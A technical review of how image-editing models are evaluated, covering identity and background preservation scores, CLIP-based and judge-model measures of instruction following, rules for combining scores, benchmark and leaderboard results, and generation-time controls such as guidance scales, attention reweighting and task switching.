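Small changes to the eyes or jaw can make someone look like another person. Researchers often measure whether identity was preserved by using a face-recognition network to turn the original and edited faces into embeddings, then taking their cosine similarity. The score depends on the network, and it means little if the same network helped to produce the edit. Nguyen and colleagues tested this measure on face swapping, where the aim is to match a second person's face instead of preserving the first. Their method, which used the face-recognition network ArcFace to guide the edit, scored 0.84 when the same network measured the result, compared with 0.61 for DiffFace, a rival method. When they measured with another version of ArcFace,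 their method scored 0.55 and DiffFace scored 0.56.

Several papers report identity loss in ordinary portraits. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tests open editors on 84 portraits chosen to vary in race, gender and age. It finds that editors can change a person's apparent demographic traits when the instruction doesn't ask for it, and that they preserve identity better for some groups than for others. Its instructions are deliberately difficult, so its results probably overstate how often this happens in casual use. *PicturePerfect* (2026) finds that SeeDream 4.0, a general-purpose editor, produces good-looking pictures but tends to change the person's identity. This finding is evidence that the failure occurs, but it comes from a visual comparison with the paper's own face-editing method and doesn't measure how often.

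The risk is greater when the request concerns the face. According to *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), edits to hairstyle, age or expression can shift the identity embedding, especially when guidance is strong or the user edits the picture repeatedly. Some of that shift may be legitimate, since a request to make someone look 30 years older ought to change the face. An identity score can't separate the aging from an accidental change of person.

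*When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) provides more detailed measurements from medicine, using edited photographs of retinas, whose features differ from person to person. Even minor edits could remove much of what identified the eye. The damage was worst with SDEdit, a method that adds noise to the source and then removes it, when the researchers chose its settings only for realism and successful editing. Readers then judged the edited eye to be a different one more often than the same one. A gentler setting preserved identity better with little loss of realism or editing success. With the two other methods, InstructPix2Pix and Prompt-to-Prompt, readers judged identity about as well as they did with pairs of real photographs. These results may not apply to portraits or newer editors, but they show that a picture can look real and follow the instruction while no longer depicting the same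 patient.

### What an edit mask assumes

Scoring preservation only outside a mask treats every change inside the mask as acceptable and every change outside it as damage. But an instruction can imply changes outside the mask. If a lamp's glow falls on the wall beyond the mask, an editor that removes the lamp but leaves the glow will score better than one that removes both.

The first assumption fails when the mask covers something that should stay. A mask for adding glasses to a portrait has to cover the eyes, so an editor could change the eye color without losing any points. An editor can also get a perfect score outside the mask by pasting the original back, even if this leaves a visible seam. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* describes such seams and notes that blending them away can let the edit leak into the surroundings again.

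A global edit, such as changing the season, may leave nothing outside the mask to score. Jiang and colleagues found a usable background in only 556 of the 700 cases in PIE-Bench, the benchmark that PIE-Bench++ extends, so their background score excludes the other 144, about a fifth. Such an average reflects how an editor handles local edits and may be a poor measure of how it handles a request like "make it winter".

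A person also has to draw the mask, or a program has to estimate it. For a second benchmark of 80 cases, Jiang and colleagues used a segmentation model, which finds the region of a picture that matches a description. When the instruction was to add an object, the source did not yet contain it, so they marked the nearest relevant object instead. They then widened each mask by 16 pixels on every side, which enlarges the masked area by 74% for an object 100 pixels square. The margin keeps the edges of the edit from counting as damage, but it also hides any side effects close to the object. This procedure gave usable masks for 65 cases. For the other 15, they compared nearly the whole picture, so the requested change counted against the editor.

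Jiang and colleagues used the same masks for every editor, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove these errors. Fixing a mask in advance also sets where the edit should go, so a cake added on the other side of the table counts as damage to the background.

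## Measuring instruction following and combining the two scores

Preservation scores alone would favor an editor that does nothing, so researchers also measure instruction following. They usually have no reference image to compare the output with, and many requests can be fulfilled well in several ways. Most methods therefore compare the output with a written description or ask a model what the output shows.

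### Comparing the output with a description

CLIP text similarity uses the same network as CLIP-I but compares the output with a caption instead of another picture. If E is CLIP's embedding of a picture or a text, T is the output and c is a caption of the finished edit, the score is

cos(E(T), E(c))

For a request to add glasses to a portrait, c might be "a woman wearing glasses". The source doesn't appear in the formula, so a picture of another woman in glasses can score just as well. In *VIEScore*, Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that the measure can't detect over-editing, and that the average for any decent method falls between 0.25 and 0.35, which makes methods hard to tell apart. On pictures generated from captions, they found a correlation of −0.08 between CLIP scores and human ratings, compared with 0.50 between human raters.

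Directional CLIP similarity brings the source, S, back in. It also needs two texts, one describing the scene before the edit and one describing it afterwards:

cos(E(T) − E(S), E(after) − E(before))

The subtraction removes most of what the two pictures have in common, so the score depends on whether the picture changed in the same way as the words. Brooks and colleagues used this measure to choose the training pairs for InstructPix2Pix. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* proposes BPM, a metric that applies the measure only to the edited object. A language model names the object before and after the edit, a detector finds it in both pictures, and CLIP compares the two crops. In three comparisons between pairs of editors, this version matched people's choice of the better-executed edit in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 48% to 62% for CLIP text similarity.

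The directional formula handles under-editing poorly. If the editor returns the source unchanged, E(T) − E(S) is zero and has no direction, so the cosine is undefined and a programmer has to choose a value for it. If the output is nearly identical to the source, compression noise may determine the direction. The cosine also doesn't measure the size of the change, so a few faint lines around the eyes could score as well as a complete pair of glasses.

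### Questions and judge models

Another approach is to have a model answer questions about the edited picture. For each of the 1,080 edits in GIE-Bench, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write a multiple-choice question with two to five possible answers. For the instruction "Change the color of the mug to red", the question is "What color is the mug?" GPT-4o then answers from the edited picture, normally without seeing the source or the instruction. It answered 17% of the questions correctly from the unedited photographs, which is about the score an editor would get by changing nothing. Two of the ten editors tested scored lower, at 5% and 8%.

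A question about an edited image tests only the fact it asks about. If the editor was told to make a mug red and also changed its shape, the image still passes the question "Is the mug red?" Similarly, if the editor removed a ball from a lawn but left its shadow, the image passes the question "Is the ball gone?"

In the VIEScore method, a judge model gives each edit two scores from 0 to 10. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reprints the prompt. The first score measures how well the edit follows the instruction. The second is labeled "degree of overediting" in the prompt, although 10 is the best score and means "a minimally edited yet effective version of the original". A score of 0 means that the scene is completely different from the original.

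The word "effective" mixes instruction following into what should be a preservation score. A judge could reasonably give an unchanged output a 10 because nothing was damaged, or a low score because the edit had no effect. The low end of the scale is a problem for global edits, since a street correctly changed from summer to winter may look like a completely different scene.

### How accurate the judges are

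Ku and colleagues tested VIEScore on seven kinds of image generation and editing. With GPT-4o as the judge, its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.4, close to the 0.45 between human raters, but it did worse on editing than on generating images. *The Promise of RL for Autoregressive Image Editing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 on editing tasks for the part of the score that covers the instruction and over-editing, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. These figures are hard to interpret because a judge can't agree closely with raters who disagree among themselves.

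In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the judges' errors more directly with a test called FIRM-Bench. Human experts rated 301 edits for "execution", meaning instruction following, and 256 for "consistency", meaning preservation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each judge's mean absolute error is the average distance between its ratings and the experts' ratings.

| Judge | Error on instruction following | Error on preservation |
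|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Always answering 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The last row is calculated rather than tested. Zhao and colleagues selected edits so that the experts' ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, which means a judge that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 on average. Gemini 3 Pro roughly halves that error on both measures. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, reduces it by only a quarter when rating preservation.

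Zhao and colleagues trained a much smaller judge, FIRM-Edit-8B. They had noticed that models were better at describing the differences between two pictures than at scoring an edit. To make training data, they had one model list the differences between the source and the output, and a second model assign scores using that list. General-purpose Qwen judges gave higher scores than FIRM-Edit-8B, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the Qwen judges overlooking small changes. If so, such judges are too lenient toward side effects in particular.

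Other tests also suggest that judges have more trouble with preservation. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) includes 2,251 pairs of edits in which all five annotators preferred the same edit. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them on 83% of the pairs about instruction following but only 60% of those about preservation. The judge's prompt also matters. A more detailed one raised the agreement of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open judge, by about 13 percentage points.

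In *GEditBench v2*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four judge models and found that judges do better when they compare two edits than when they score each one separately. Their own judge, PVC-Judge, decides which of two edits better preserves the source. It agreed with human experts on 81.8% of 3,506 pairs, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.1. *VIEScore2* (2026) instead uses a judge that can also mark on a grid where it detects defects, so a person can check whether a supposed side effect is really there.

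### How the rule for combining scores decides the winner

Many benchmarks rank editors by combining instruction following and preservation into one number. Suppose three editors receive the same request, and a judge scores each output from 0 to 10 on both measures. The geometric mean in the table is the square root of the product of the two scores.

| Output | Following | Preservation | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
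|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged return | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Over-edit | 10 | 6 | 8 | 7.7 | 6 |
| Careful edit | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 |

The over-edit scores highest under the mean and the geometric mean, but the careful edit scores highest under the minimum. Returning the input unchanged scores 5 under the mean, the same as an edit that scores 5 on both measures, and 0 under the other two rules.

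Weighting the mean doesn't remove the problem. With more than 60% of the weight on preservation, the careful edit scores higher than the over-edit, and above about 78%, returning the input unchanged scores higher than both. The right weight depends on the purpose, since a slightly different background that might be acceptable in a party invitation may not be in a medical photograph. Taking the minimum avoids choosing a weight but ignores the better of the two scores, so an edit that scores 7 and 10 gets the same 7 as one that scores 7 and 7.

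Judge errors make close comparisons like this one unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro's average error of 0.57 on a five-point scale corresponds to about 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is more than the difference between the over-edit and the careful edit under any of the three rules. Averaging over hundreds of pictures reduces random errors but does not correct for a judge that regularly misses side effects.

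GEdit-Bench, a widely used benchmark by Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Step1X-Edit*, scores edits with VIEScore, which combines the minimum with the geometric mean:

overall = √( min(following, over-editing) × min(naturalness, freedom from artifacts) )

The first minimum is called semantic consistency and the second perceptual quality. If both edits in the example have a perceptual quality of 9, the careful edit scores 7.9 overall and the over-edit 7.3. If the over-edit's perceptual quality is 10 and the careful edit's is 8, the over-edit scores higher, with 7.7 against 7.5. Taking the minimum lowers the score of an edit that damages the source, but higher perceptual quality can make up for it.

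*SketchAssist* (2025) explains that the minimum is taken for each picture before averaging. Suppose an editor returns half of its pictures unchanged, scoring 0 for following the instruction and 10 for preserving the input, and completely redraws the other half, scoring 10 and 0. It averages 5 on each measure, so the minimum of the averages is 5. Taking the minimum for each picture first gives 0, which is fairer because the editor never produced a usable result.

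Zhao and colleagues accidentally tested the rule on a real editor when a poorly chosen training reward led their model to return its input almost unchanged. Its overall GEdit-Bench score fell from 7.54 to 1.06, even though its perceptual quality rose from 7.86 to 8.71. On ImgEdit, a benchmark scored from 1 to 5, its score fell from 4.35 to 2.17. An average of picture quality and preservation would have rewarded this failure.

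Some benchmarks built on VIEScore change how it combines scores. MultiEditBench, from *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026), replaces the first minimum with a mean. If its judge gave an unchanged output 0 for following the instruction and 10 for everything else, the overall score would be 7.1 instead of 0. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) argues that VIEScore's semantic consistency score misses unintended changes outside the edited region. It scores preservation separately and takes the geometric mean of all the scores, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

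BPM uses a weighted sum:

BPM = 0.7 × (following + preservation) + 0.3 × (position + size)

BPM measures instruction following by the directional CLIP similarity of the edited object and bases preservation on the L2 distance outside the masks. It rescales both to run from 0 to 1. Position and size each score 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. Because the total is a sum, high scores can make up for low ones. If the request is to recolor a mug and the editor returns the source image unchanged, the result could still earn full marks for preservation, position and size, for a total of 1.3 out of 2.

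BPM agreed with people fairly well. The researchers collected human ratings for 960 edited pictures and checked how often each metric picked the same edit as the raters. For local edits, BPM agreed with the raters 80% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. For global edits, BPM agreed 83% of the time, barely more than plain CLIP text similarity at 82%.

In a second test, each metric compared a good edit, the source with added noise, and a new picture generated from the instruction. BPM ranked the good edit first 87% of the time and GPT-4o 78% of the time, while CLIP text similarity ranked the new picture first 83% of the time. Because the copy of the source was noisy, this test doesn't show how BPM would rank an unchanged copy.

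### Where the models stand

| Benchmark | Size | Instruction following | Preservation | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIE-Bench (May 2025) | 1,080 edits | Multiple-choice questions | Similarity outside a mask | None |
| BPM (2025) | 960 rated pictures | CLIP on the edited object, plus its position and size | L2 distance outside the masks | Weighted sum |
| GEdit-Bench (April 2025) | 606 requests | Judge's score | Same judge's over-editing score | Minimum, then geometric mean |
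| GEditBench v2 (March 2026) | 1,200 requests | GPT-4o compares pairs | PVC-Judge compares pairs | Rating from all comparisons |
| Edit-Compass (May 2026) | 2,388 edits | Judge's score, 1 to 5 | Judge's score, 1 to 5 | Overall score, 1 to 5 |

The editors in GIE-Bench are now old, but its results show why the two measures need separate scores. GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's editor at the time, led on instruction following with 85% of the questions right, followed by OmniGen with 61%. However, GPT-Image-1's SSIM outside the masks was only 0.57. OneDiffusion had the highest SSIM, 0.96, but got only 30% of the questions right. GPT-Image-1 often altered background textures, lighting and objects unrelated to the request. It ranked third on CLIP similarity outside the mask, so it often kept the content of the background while changing how it looked.

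Qian and colleagues chose not to combine the two scores because doing so would hide the trade-off. Their results also show that the ranking depends on how the two measures are scaled. GPT-Image-1 ranks first on the plain mean of question accuracy and SSIM, with 0.71, and MagicBrush second, with 0.68. If each measure is rescaled before averaging so that the worst of the ten editors gets 0 and the best gets 1, MagicBrush leads with 0.68 and GPT-Image-1 drops to third with 0.61.

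GEdit-Bench and its successor, GEditBench v2, use requests that people posted on sites such as Reddit. The first version covers 11 types of edit, with instructions in English and Chinese. The second covers 23, including a category of 100 popular requests that fit none of the others. Jiang and colleagues tested 16 editors and converted the pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings. An editor rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The table shows six of the editors, along with ratings from public votes on a separate set of edits, recorded in March 2026.

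| Editor | Following | Preservation | Visual quality | All comparisons | Public votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1,260 | 846 | 1,149 | 1,071 | 1,270 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1,126 | 1,108 | 1,066 | 1,096 | 1,251 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1,111 | 1,030 | 1,142 | 1,089 | 1,196 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 1,083 | 1,019 | 1,025 | 1,039 | 1,166 |
| GLM-Image | 787 | 1,109 | 1,023 | 979 | 930 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext (dev) | 849 | 840 | 900 | 869 | 1,017 |

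GPT Image 1.5 resembled its predecessor, ranking first on instruction following but second to last on preservation. By these ratings, it would beat Nano Banana Pro on instruction following about 68% of the time and lose to it on preservation about 82% of the time. GLM-Image ranked first on preservation and last on instruction following, which Jiang and colleagues call an "under-editing" trap. Its combined rating is still well above that of Kontext, which follows instructions better.

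GPT Image 1.5's low preservation rating may partly reflect PVC-Judge's training. The training pairs for local edits relied on measures including SSIM and LPIPS, and SSIM can fall sharply when a background shifts by a pixel. The pairs came from seven open editors and included no GPT Image outputs. PVC-Judge agrees with human experts more often than GPT-5.1 does, so it probably also detects real damage, but nobody has shown how much of the 262-point gap a person would notice.

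Nano Banana Pro shows that an editor can do well on both measures. In GEditBench v2, it came second on following and was one point behind first place on preservation. It also did well on both in Edit-Compass, which tested 29 editors but none from OpenAI. On general edits, it scored 4.76 for following and 4.70 for preservation, compared with 4.61 and 4.39 for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, the strongest open editor overall. The gap was much wider on visual reasoning, where the editor has to solve a problem, such as finding the best path, and draw the answer. Nano Banana Pro scored 3.61 and 4.25 there, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 1.26 and 2.53.

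On the same tasks with Chinese instructions, Kontext scored much like an editor that does nothing. It got 1.01 for following, almost the lowest possible score, but its 4.43 for preservation and 4.85 for visual quality were the highest of any editor. It followed general requests reasonably well in English, scoring 3.53, compared with 1.47 in Chinese. An editor that can't understand a request may leave the picture clean and mostly intact.

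None of these five benchmarks gives separate scores for GPT Image 2 and its successors or for Nano Banana 3. The most recent standings come from a preference vote, Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*. In September 2026, it ranked the two versions of GPT Image 2.5 first and second, with 1,181 and 1,162 points, ahead of MAI-Image-2.6 with 1,135. GPT Image 2 had 1,122, and GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro were nearly tied at 1,102 and 1,099. GPT-Image-2.6 and Nano Banana 3 came out later. These ratings measure overall preference, so they don't show whether the newer editors preserve more of the source or simply carry out requests better.

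According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *GPT Image 2.5来了，OpenAI开始抄Banana的作业* (2026), OpenAI's Images 2.0 often changed the whole picture when the user wanted a local edit, and could even move the subject. OpenAI told users that version 2.5 can instead change only what they specify and keep the rest as intact as possible. One early trial shows why this claim needs independent measurement. Willison (2026), in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, asked the new model to add a raccoon scientist studying a chart. The model added the raccoon, but also a desk with a mug, printed charts and a stack of books. Whether these props count as part of the scene or as side effects depends on how strictly one reads the instruction.

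### What public votes reward

Preference votes involve far more people than any of these studies. By February 2026, Arena (2026), a site where visitors compare AI outputs, had collected 23.9 million votes on 38 image editors. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, voters see two edits made from the same source and instruction, without the editors' names. They choose the one they prefer and are not asked to look for side effects.

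The GEditBench v2 results suggest that public votes depend mostly on instruction following. Across the benchmark's 16 editors, the rank correlation with public votes, calculated from the published ratings, is 0.98 for instruction following, 0.69 for visual quality and 0.12 for preservation. Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between public votes and their combined rating, as evidence that the combined rating reflects human preferences. But instruction following alone predicts the votes better.

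That doesn't prove voters ignore side effects, because the editors differ more in following than in preservation, so following has more chance to decide a vote. The votes and the benchmark also used different pictures. Preservation may matter more among the strongest editors. Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5 are only 15 points apart on following, and Seedream has the better visual quality, but Nano Banana Pro is 78 points ahead on preservation and 55 points ahead in the public vote. This is only one pair, and other differences between the two editors could explain the gap in votes.

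In one smaller study, people seemed to favor preservation. Liu and colleagues had 55 people compare edits by four systems without knowing which system made them. On the requests that all four systems accepted, participants rated Gemini 2 Flash highest, although the judge model had ranked it last. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how well Gemini preserved people's identities. On the full set of requests, however, GPT-4o came first and Gemini third.

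People can evidently see side effects when they look for them. Qian and colleagues asked four annotators to rate preservation separately on 100 edits, and the resulting ranking of nine editors correlated at 0.83 to 0.95 with the automatic measures outside the masks. Voters choosing between two pictures may notice a missing pair of glasses immediately but never check whether the wallpaper is the same, or they may see the wallpaper change and not mind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show people pairs of edits that follow the instruction equally well but differ in preservation, and ask first which they prefer and then what changed.

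## Controls that shift the balance at generation time

Many editors have controls that make an edit stronger or keep the output closer to the source without retraining the model. Suppose an editor scores 9 for preservation and 5 for instruction following at one setting of such a control, 7 and 7 at a second, and 5 and 9 at a third. These pairs lie on the editor's *trade-off curve*, the set of score pairs that one model reaches as a control varies.

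Moving along the curve raises one score at the expense of the other, while moving the whole curve raises one score without lowering the other. If a new method scores 6 for preservation and 8 for following, it follows instructions better than the old editor did at its middle setting, but the old editor could probably also reach 6 and 8 with a small adjustment to its control. A method that scores 8 and 8 is beyond the old curve. A fair comparison therefore varies the controls of both methods and compares one score where the other is equal. Papers often report only one setting per method, which makes it hard to tell whether the curve moved.

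### Noise strength in SDEdit

SDEdit, a method from 2021, edits with an ordinary text-to-image model. Instead of starting from pure noise, it starts from the source with some noise mixed in, then removes the noise while following a caption of the desired picture. In the notation used earlier for Kontext, with y now standing for the source's latent, the starting point is

(1 − s)·y + s·ε

where s is the *strength*. (Stable Diffusion mixes signal and noise in different proportions, but the idea is the same.) At a strength of 0 the source comes back unchanged, and at 1 nothing of it remains. In between, the noise hides fine detail before it hides the broad layout, so the model keeps the composition and redraws the details.

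SDEdit's strength setting applies to the whole image. To add glasses to a portrait, the strength must be high enough for the model to redraw the area around the eyes, but that much noise also erases the pattern on the wallpaper. Brooks and colleagues found that SDEdit works reasonably well when the style changes and the content stays roughly constant, but has trouble preserving identity and isolating single objects, especially in larger edits.

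### The two guidance scales of InstructPix2Pix

InstructPix2Pix has separate controls for the source and the instruction. Both rely on *classifier-free guidance*, which compares what a network predicts with and without a piece of information and then exaggerates the difference. To make this possible, Brooks and colleagues blanked out the source in 5% of training examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%. The network therefore learned to make predictions with any of them missing. At each step of generation, the editor combines three predictions:

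ẽ = e(∅, ∅) + s_I·[e(I, ∅) − e(∅, ∅)] + s_T·[e(I, T) − e(I, ∅)]

Here e is the network's noise prediction, I is the source, T is the instruction and ∅ marks a blank input. The first term is the prediction with neither the source nor the instruction. The bracket after s_I, the image guidance scale, is the change from adding the source. The bracket after s_T, the text guidance scale, is the further change from adding the instruction. If both scales are 1, everything cancels except e(I, T), the ordinary prediction.

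A latent holds thousands of numbers, but one is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the network predicts 0 with no conditioning, 1.0 with the source, and 1.2 with the source and the instruction. With a text scale of 7.5 and an image scale of 1.0, the result is

0 + 1.0 × (1.0 − 0) + 7.5 × (1.2 − 1.0) = 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5

Raising the image scale to 1.5 gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0. The instruction contributes 1.5 in both cases, but the source's share of the total rises from 40% to 50%. In a real latent, the two contributions usually point in different directions, so changing their relative sizes also changes the step's direction.

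The formula comes from splitting a probability into factors. The editor wants latents z that are likely given both the source and the instruction, and

P(z | I, T) ∝ P(z) · P(I | z) · P(T | I, z)

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the gradient of each part corresponds to one term of the guidance formula. An image scale of 1.5 acts roughly like raising P(I | z) to the power 1.5, which favors pictures that fit the source especially well. The instruction could also come before the source in the factorization, but Brooks and colleagues found that their order worked better.

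A high text scale also exaggerates mistakes. If the instruction should make no difference at some point in the background but shifts the prediction there by 0.02, a text scale of 7.5 turns that into 0.15. Lowering the scale to 5 reduces the stray change to 0.10, but weakens the requested change by the same third. Like SDEdit's strength, each scale applies to the whole picture. Adjusting the scales also doesn't separate changes the instruction implies from side effects. When Brooks and colleagues added boats to a photograph of a lake, their editor also added ripples, and when they added a new skyline, it added the reflection. Keeping the output closer to the source tends to weaken these implied changes along with the unwanted ones.

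Brooks and colleagues recommend text scales of 5 to 10 and image scales of 1 to 1.5, adjusted for each picture. To draw the trade-off curve for InstructPix2Pix, they held the text scale at 7.5 and raised the image scale from 1.0 to 2.2. For SDEdit, they varied the strength from 0.3 to 0.9. They measured preservation by CLIP similarity to the source and instruction following by directional CLIP similarity. Changing these settings moved each method along its own curve, but at equal directional similarity, InstructPix2Pix had notably higher CLIP similarity to the source. CLIP similarity misses much fine damage, so the comparison is weak evidence about small details. Training on the full dataset also gave a better curve than training on the smaller or unfiltered ones.

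The same control is less useful in a newer editor. Troeshestova and colleagues applied the formula to FLUX2-Klein 4B, whose normal setting amounts to an image scale of 1. Halving the scale throughout generation raised the share of GIE-Bench questions answered correctly from 73.4% to 75.2%, but lowered SSIM outside the mask from 0.805 to 0.755 and the overall GEdit-Bench score from 7.11 to 6.71. At a scale of 0, all three were worse than normal, at 72.8%, 0.700 and 5.45, so reducing the scale too far can harm both instruction following and preservation. Even at 0, the source influenced the result, because both predictions in the instruction's bracket use it.

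### Reweighting attention

Guidance adjusts a network's predictions after they are made. Other methods act earlier, during attention, when the tokens of the new picture draw information from the source and the instruction. Each new-picture token has a list of numbers called a *query*, and each token it can draw on has another list called a *key*. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets.

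Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing*, found that the keys within a layer cluster around a shared vector, which stays much the same from one picture and time step to the next. They interpret this shared part as the layer's built-in editing behavior, and each key's deviation from it as the content of that particular token. Their method, GRAG, takes a group of tokens, such as those of the source, averages their keys to get k̄, and rescales the two parts separately:

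k′ = λ·k̄ + δ·(k − k̄)

Suppose the query is 1 and two source tokens have keys of 2.2 and 1.8, so their mean k̄ is 2.0. Attention weights depend on the exponential of query times key. Raising λ from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.2 to both keys, which multiplies both raw weights by 1.22 and gives the source more influence relative to the instruction. Raising δ from 1 to 2 instead moves the keys to 2.4 and 1.6. This increases the better-matching token's weight from about 1.5 to 2.2 times the other's, so attention concentrates on the most relevant parts of the source.

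GRAG takes four lines of code and no training, and it can strengthen either preservation of the source or adherence to the instruction. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the source's tokens in Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, which respond strongly to instructions but preserve less. In Kontext they applied it to the instruction's tokens instead. In their examples, unmodified Kontext returned the picture with its content unchanged, and with GRAG it made the edit.

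They also report that varying δ changes the edit more smoothly than varying the guidance scale, and produces fewer visible flaws than altering the attention weights directly. A smoother control makes it easier to choose a balance between preserving the input and following the instruction, but it does not necessarily improve the tradeoff between them.

### Finding the edit region first

A single setting for the whole picture cannot strengthen the edit in one place and protect the rest, so another approach is to work out where the edit belongs. A method by He and colleagues does this during generation, without a mask from the user. It first finds a rough region from the attention between the instruction's words and the image tokens. It then averages the network's internal features inside and outside that region and assigns each image token to the average it resembles more. This second pass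 produces cleaner and more complete outlines than attention alone.

The method looks for an object to be removed in the source image and an object to be added in the image being generated, because each is visible only there. For a replacement, it takes the union of the regions from both images. It then keeps the largest connected piece, fills small holes and widens the result slightly.

At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 28, the method overwrites everything outside the region with the source:

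z′ = M·z + (1 − M)·[σ·ε + (1 − σ)·y]

M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, z is the current latent, and σ is the current noise level. The source needs the same noise level as the rest of the latent, or the network would get an input unlike those it was trained on. After step 15 the editor can change the whole latent again, which lets it blend the boundary but also allows small changes to the background.

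He et al. tested their method and GRAG on EdiVal-Bench, which has 572 images and nine types of edit. The benchmark measures consistency by L1 and DINO similarity on objects and background that the edit should not affect.

| Editor | Instruction following | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Step1X-Edit | 59.09 | 94.03 |
| Step1X-Edit with GRAG | 59.62 | 94.60 |
| Step1X-Edit with localization | 60.84 | 94.79 |
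| Qwen-Image-Edit | 70.80 | 90.14 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with GRAG | 67.31 | 93.33 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit with localization | 71.15 | 94.37 |

On Qwen-Image-Edit, GRAG raised consistency by 3.19 points and lowered instruction following by 3.49, or about 20 of the 572 edits. This looks like a move along the trade-off curve between the two, but the result covers only one setting, and a gentler one might have reduced instruction following less. On Step1X-Edit, GRAG improved both scores slightly.

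Localization beat both the unmodified editor and GRAG on both scores, as would be expected if it improves the trade-off between them. Nearly all of the benefit on Qwen-Image-Edit comes from consistency, since the gain of 0.35 in instruction following amounts to two edits. The consistency score also favors the method because it measures the areas that the method ties to the source. If an object's shadow falls outside the edited region, the method may preserve the shadow too, and this kind of consistency score would not penalize that.

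Preserving the source for longer can make edits look less natural. When He and colleagues added an overwrite at step 20, naturalness fell slightly for additions, removals and replacements, and they describe flaws near object boundaries where the old background and the new object do not fit together. When Qwen-Image-Edit changed the camera's viewpoint, the overwritten background returned part of the scene to its old layout, and the output looked stitched together.

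### Dropping the source for six steps

Troeshestova and colleagues did the reverse, removing the source for part of the run. They had noticed that how much editors rely on the source varies with the edit. Near the start of generation, FLUX2-Klein 4B attended to the source strongly across the whole picture when changing the lighting, only on the kept foreground when replacing the background, and weakly everywhere when applying makeup. For some edits, attention to the source kept fading during generation, while for local edits it often lasted until the end. The team reasoned that where the editor had largely stopped using the source, keeping it might restrict the new picture without helping much.

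Their method, task switching, uses the fact that some editors can also generate pictures from captions. The schedule for a run of 50 steps, numbered from 0, is as follows:

| Steps | Image input | Text input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Source | Instruction |
| 10 to 15 | None | Caption of the finished picture |
| 16 to 49 | Source | Instruction |

A vision-language model writes a caption beforehand from the source and the instruction. The editor works on the same latent throughout, so the layout from the early steps carries over. Switching between editing and caption-based generation is safest in the middle of the run, because the two push the latent in very different directions at the start and, for local edits, diverge again near the end.

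The switch raised the scores of all three editors on GIE-Bench's questions, on ImgEdit and on GEdit-Bench's perceptual quality.

| Editor | GIE-Bench | ImgEdit | Perceptual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX2-Klein 4B | 73.4% to 76.5% | 3.74 to 3.99 | 7.46 to 7.90 |
| FLUX2-Klein 9B | 77.9% to 81.3% | 4.02 to 4.23 | 7.79 to 7.91 |
| BAGEL | 67.2% to 72.4% | 3.32 to 3.44 | 6.38 to 6.45 |

Most of these gains are much larger than the variation between repeated runs of the unmodified editors, but BAGEL's gain of 0.07 in perceptual quality is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.09.

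The switch changes both the image input and the text input, so Troeshestova and colleagues also tested each change separately. They applied each change from step 10 to step 19 on FLUX2-Klein 4B and used Qwen3.5, an open judge model, to score the results on GEdit-Bench.

| Inputs during steps 10 to 19 | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and instruction (normal editing) | 7.91 | 7.65 | 7.33 |
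| Source and caption | 8.13 | 7.79 | 7.53 |
| Instruction only | 5.21 | 7.81 | 5.47 |
| Caption only (task switching) | 7.88 | 8.05 | 7.67 |

With only the instruction, the editor has no description of the target scene, and semantic consistency drops sharply. Troeshestova and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from switching tasks, not from either change alone. That is true of most of the gain in perceptual quality, but the caption produced more than half of the overall gain even with the source still in place.

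Rewriting the instruction was also a strong alternative to switching. When a vision-language model rewrote the instruction and nothing else changed, FLUX2-Klein 9B scored 8.10 overall on GEdit-Bench and 4.34 on ImgEdit, compared with 7.96 and 4.23 for the six-step switch. Rewriting lowered SSIM by only 0.002, far less than switching did. Switching did better on GIE-Bench and on perceptual quality, and rewriting helped BAGEL only a little.

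Whether task switching moves the trade-off curve depends on how one measures preservation. Measured by SSIM, it trades preservation for instruction following, but the judge model's scores showed no significant loss of preservation, for the reasons discussed earlier. Lengthening the interval or starting it sooner moves the editor along a curve, which improves perceptual quality but reduces semantic consistency.

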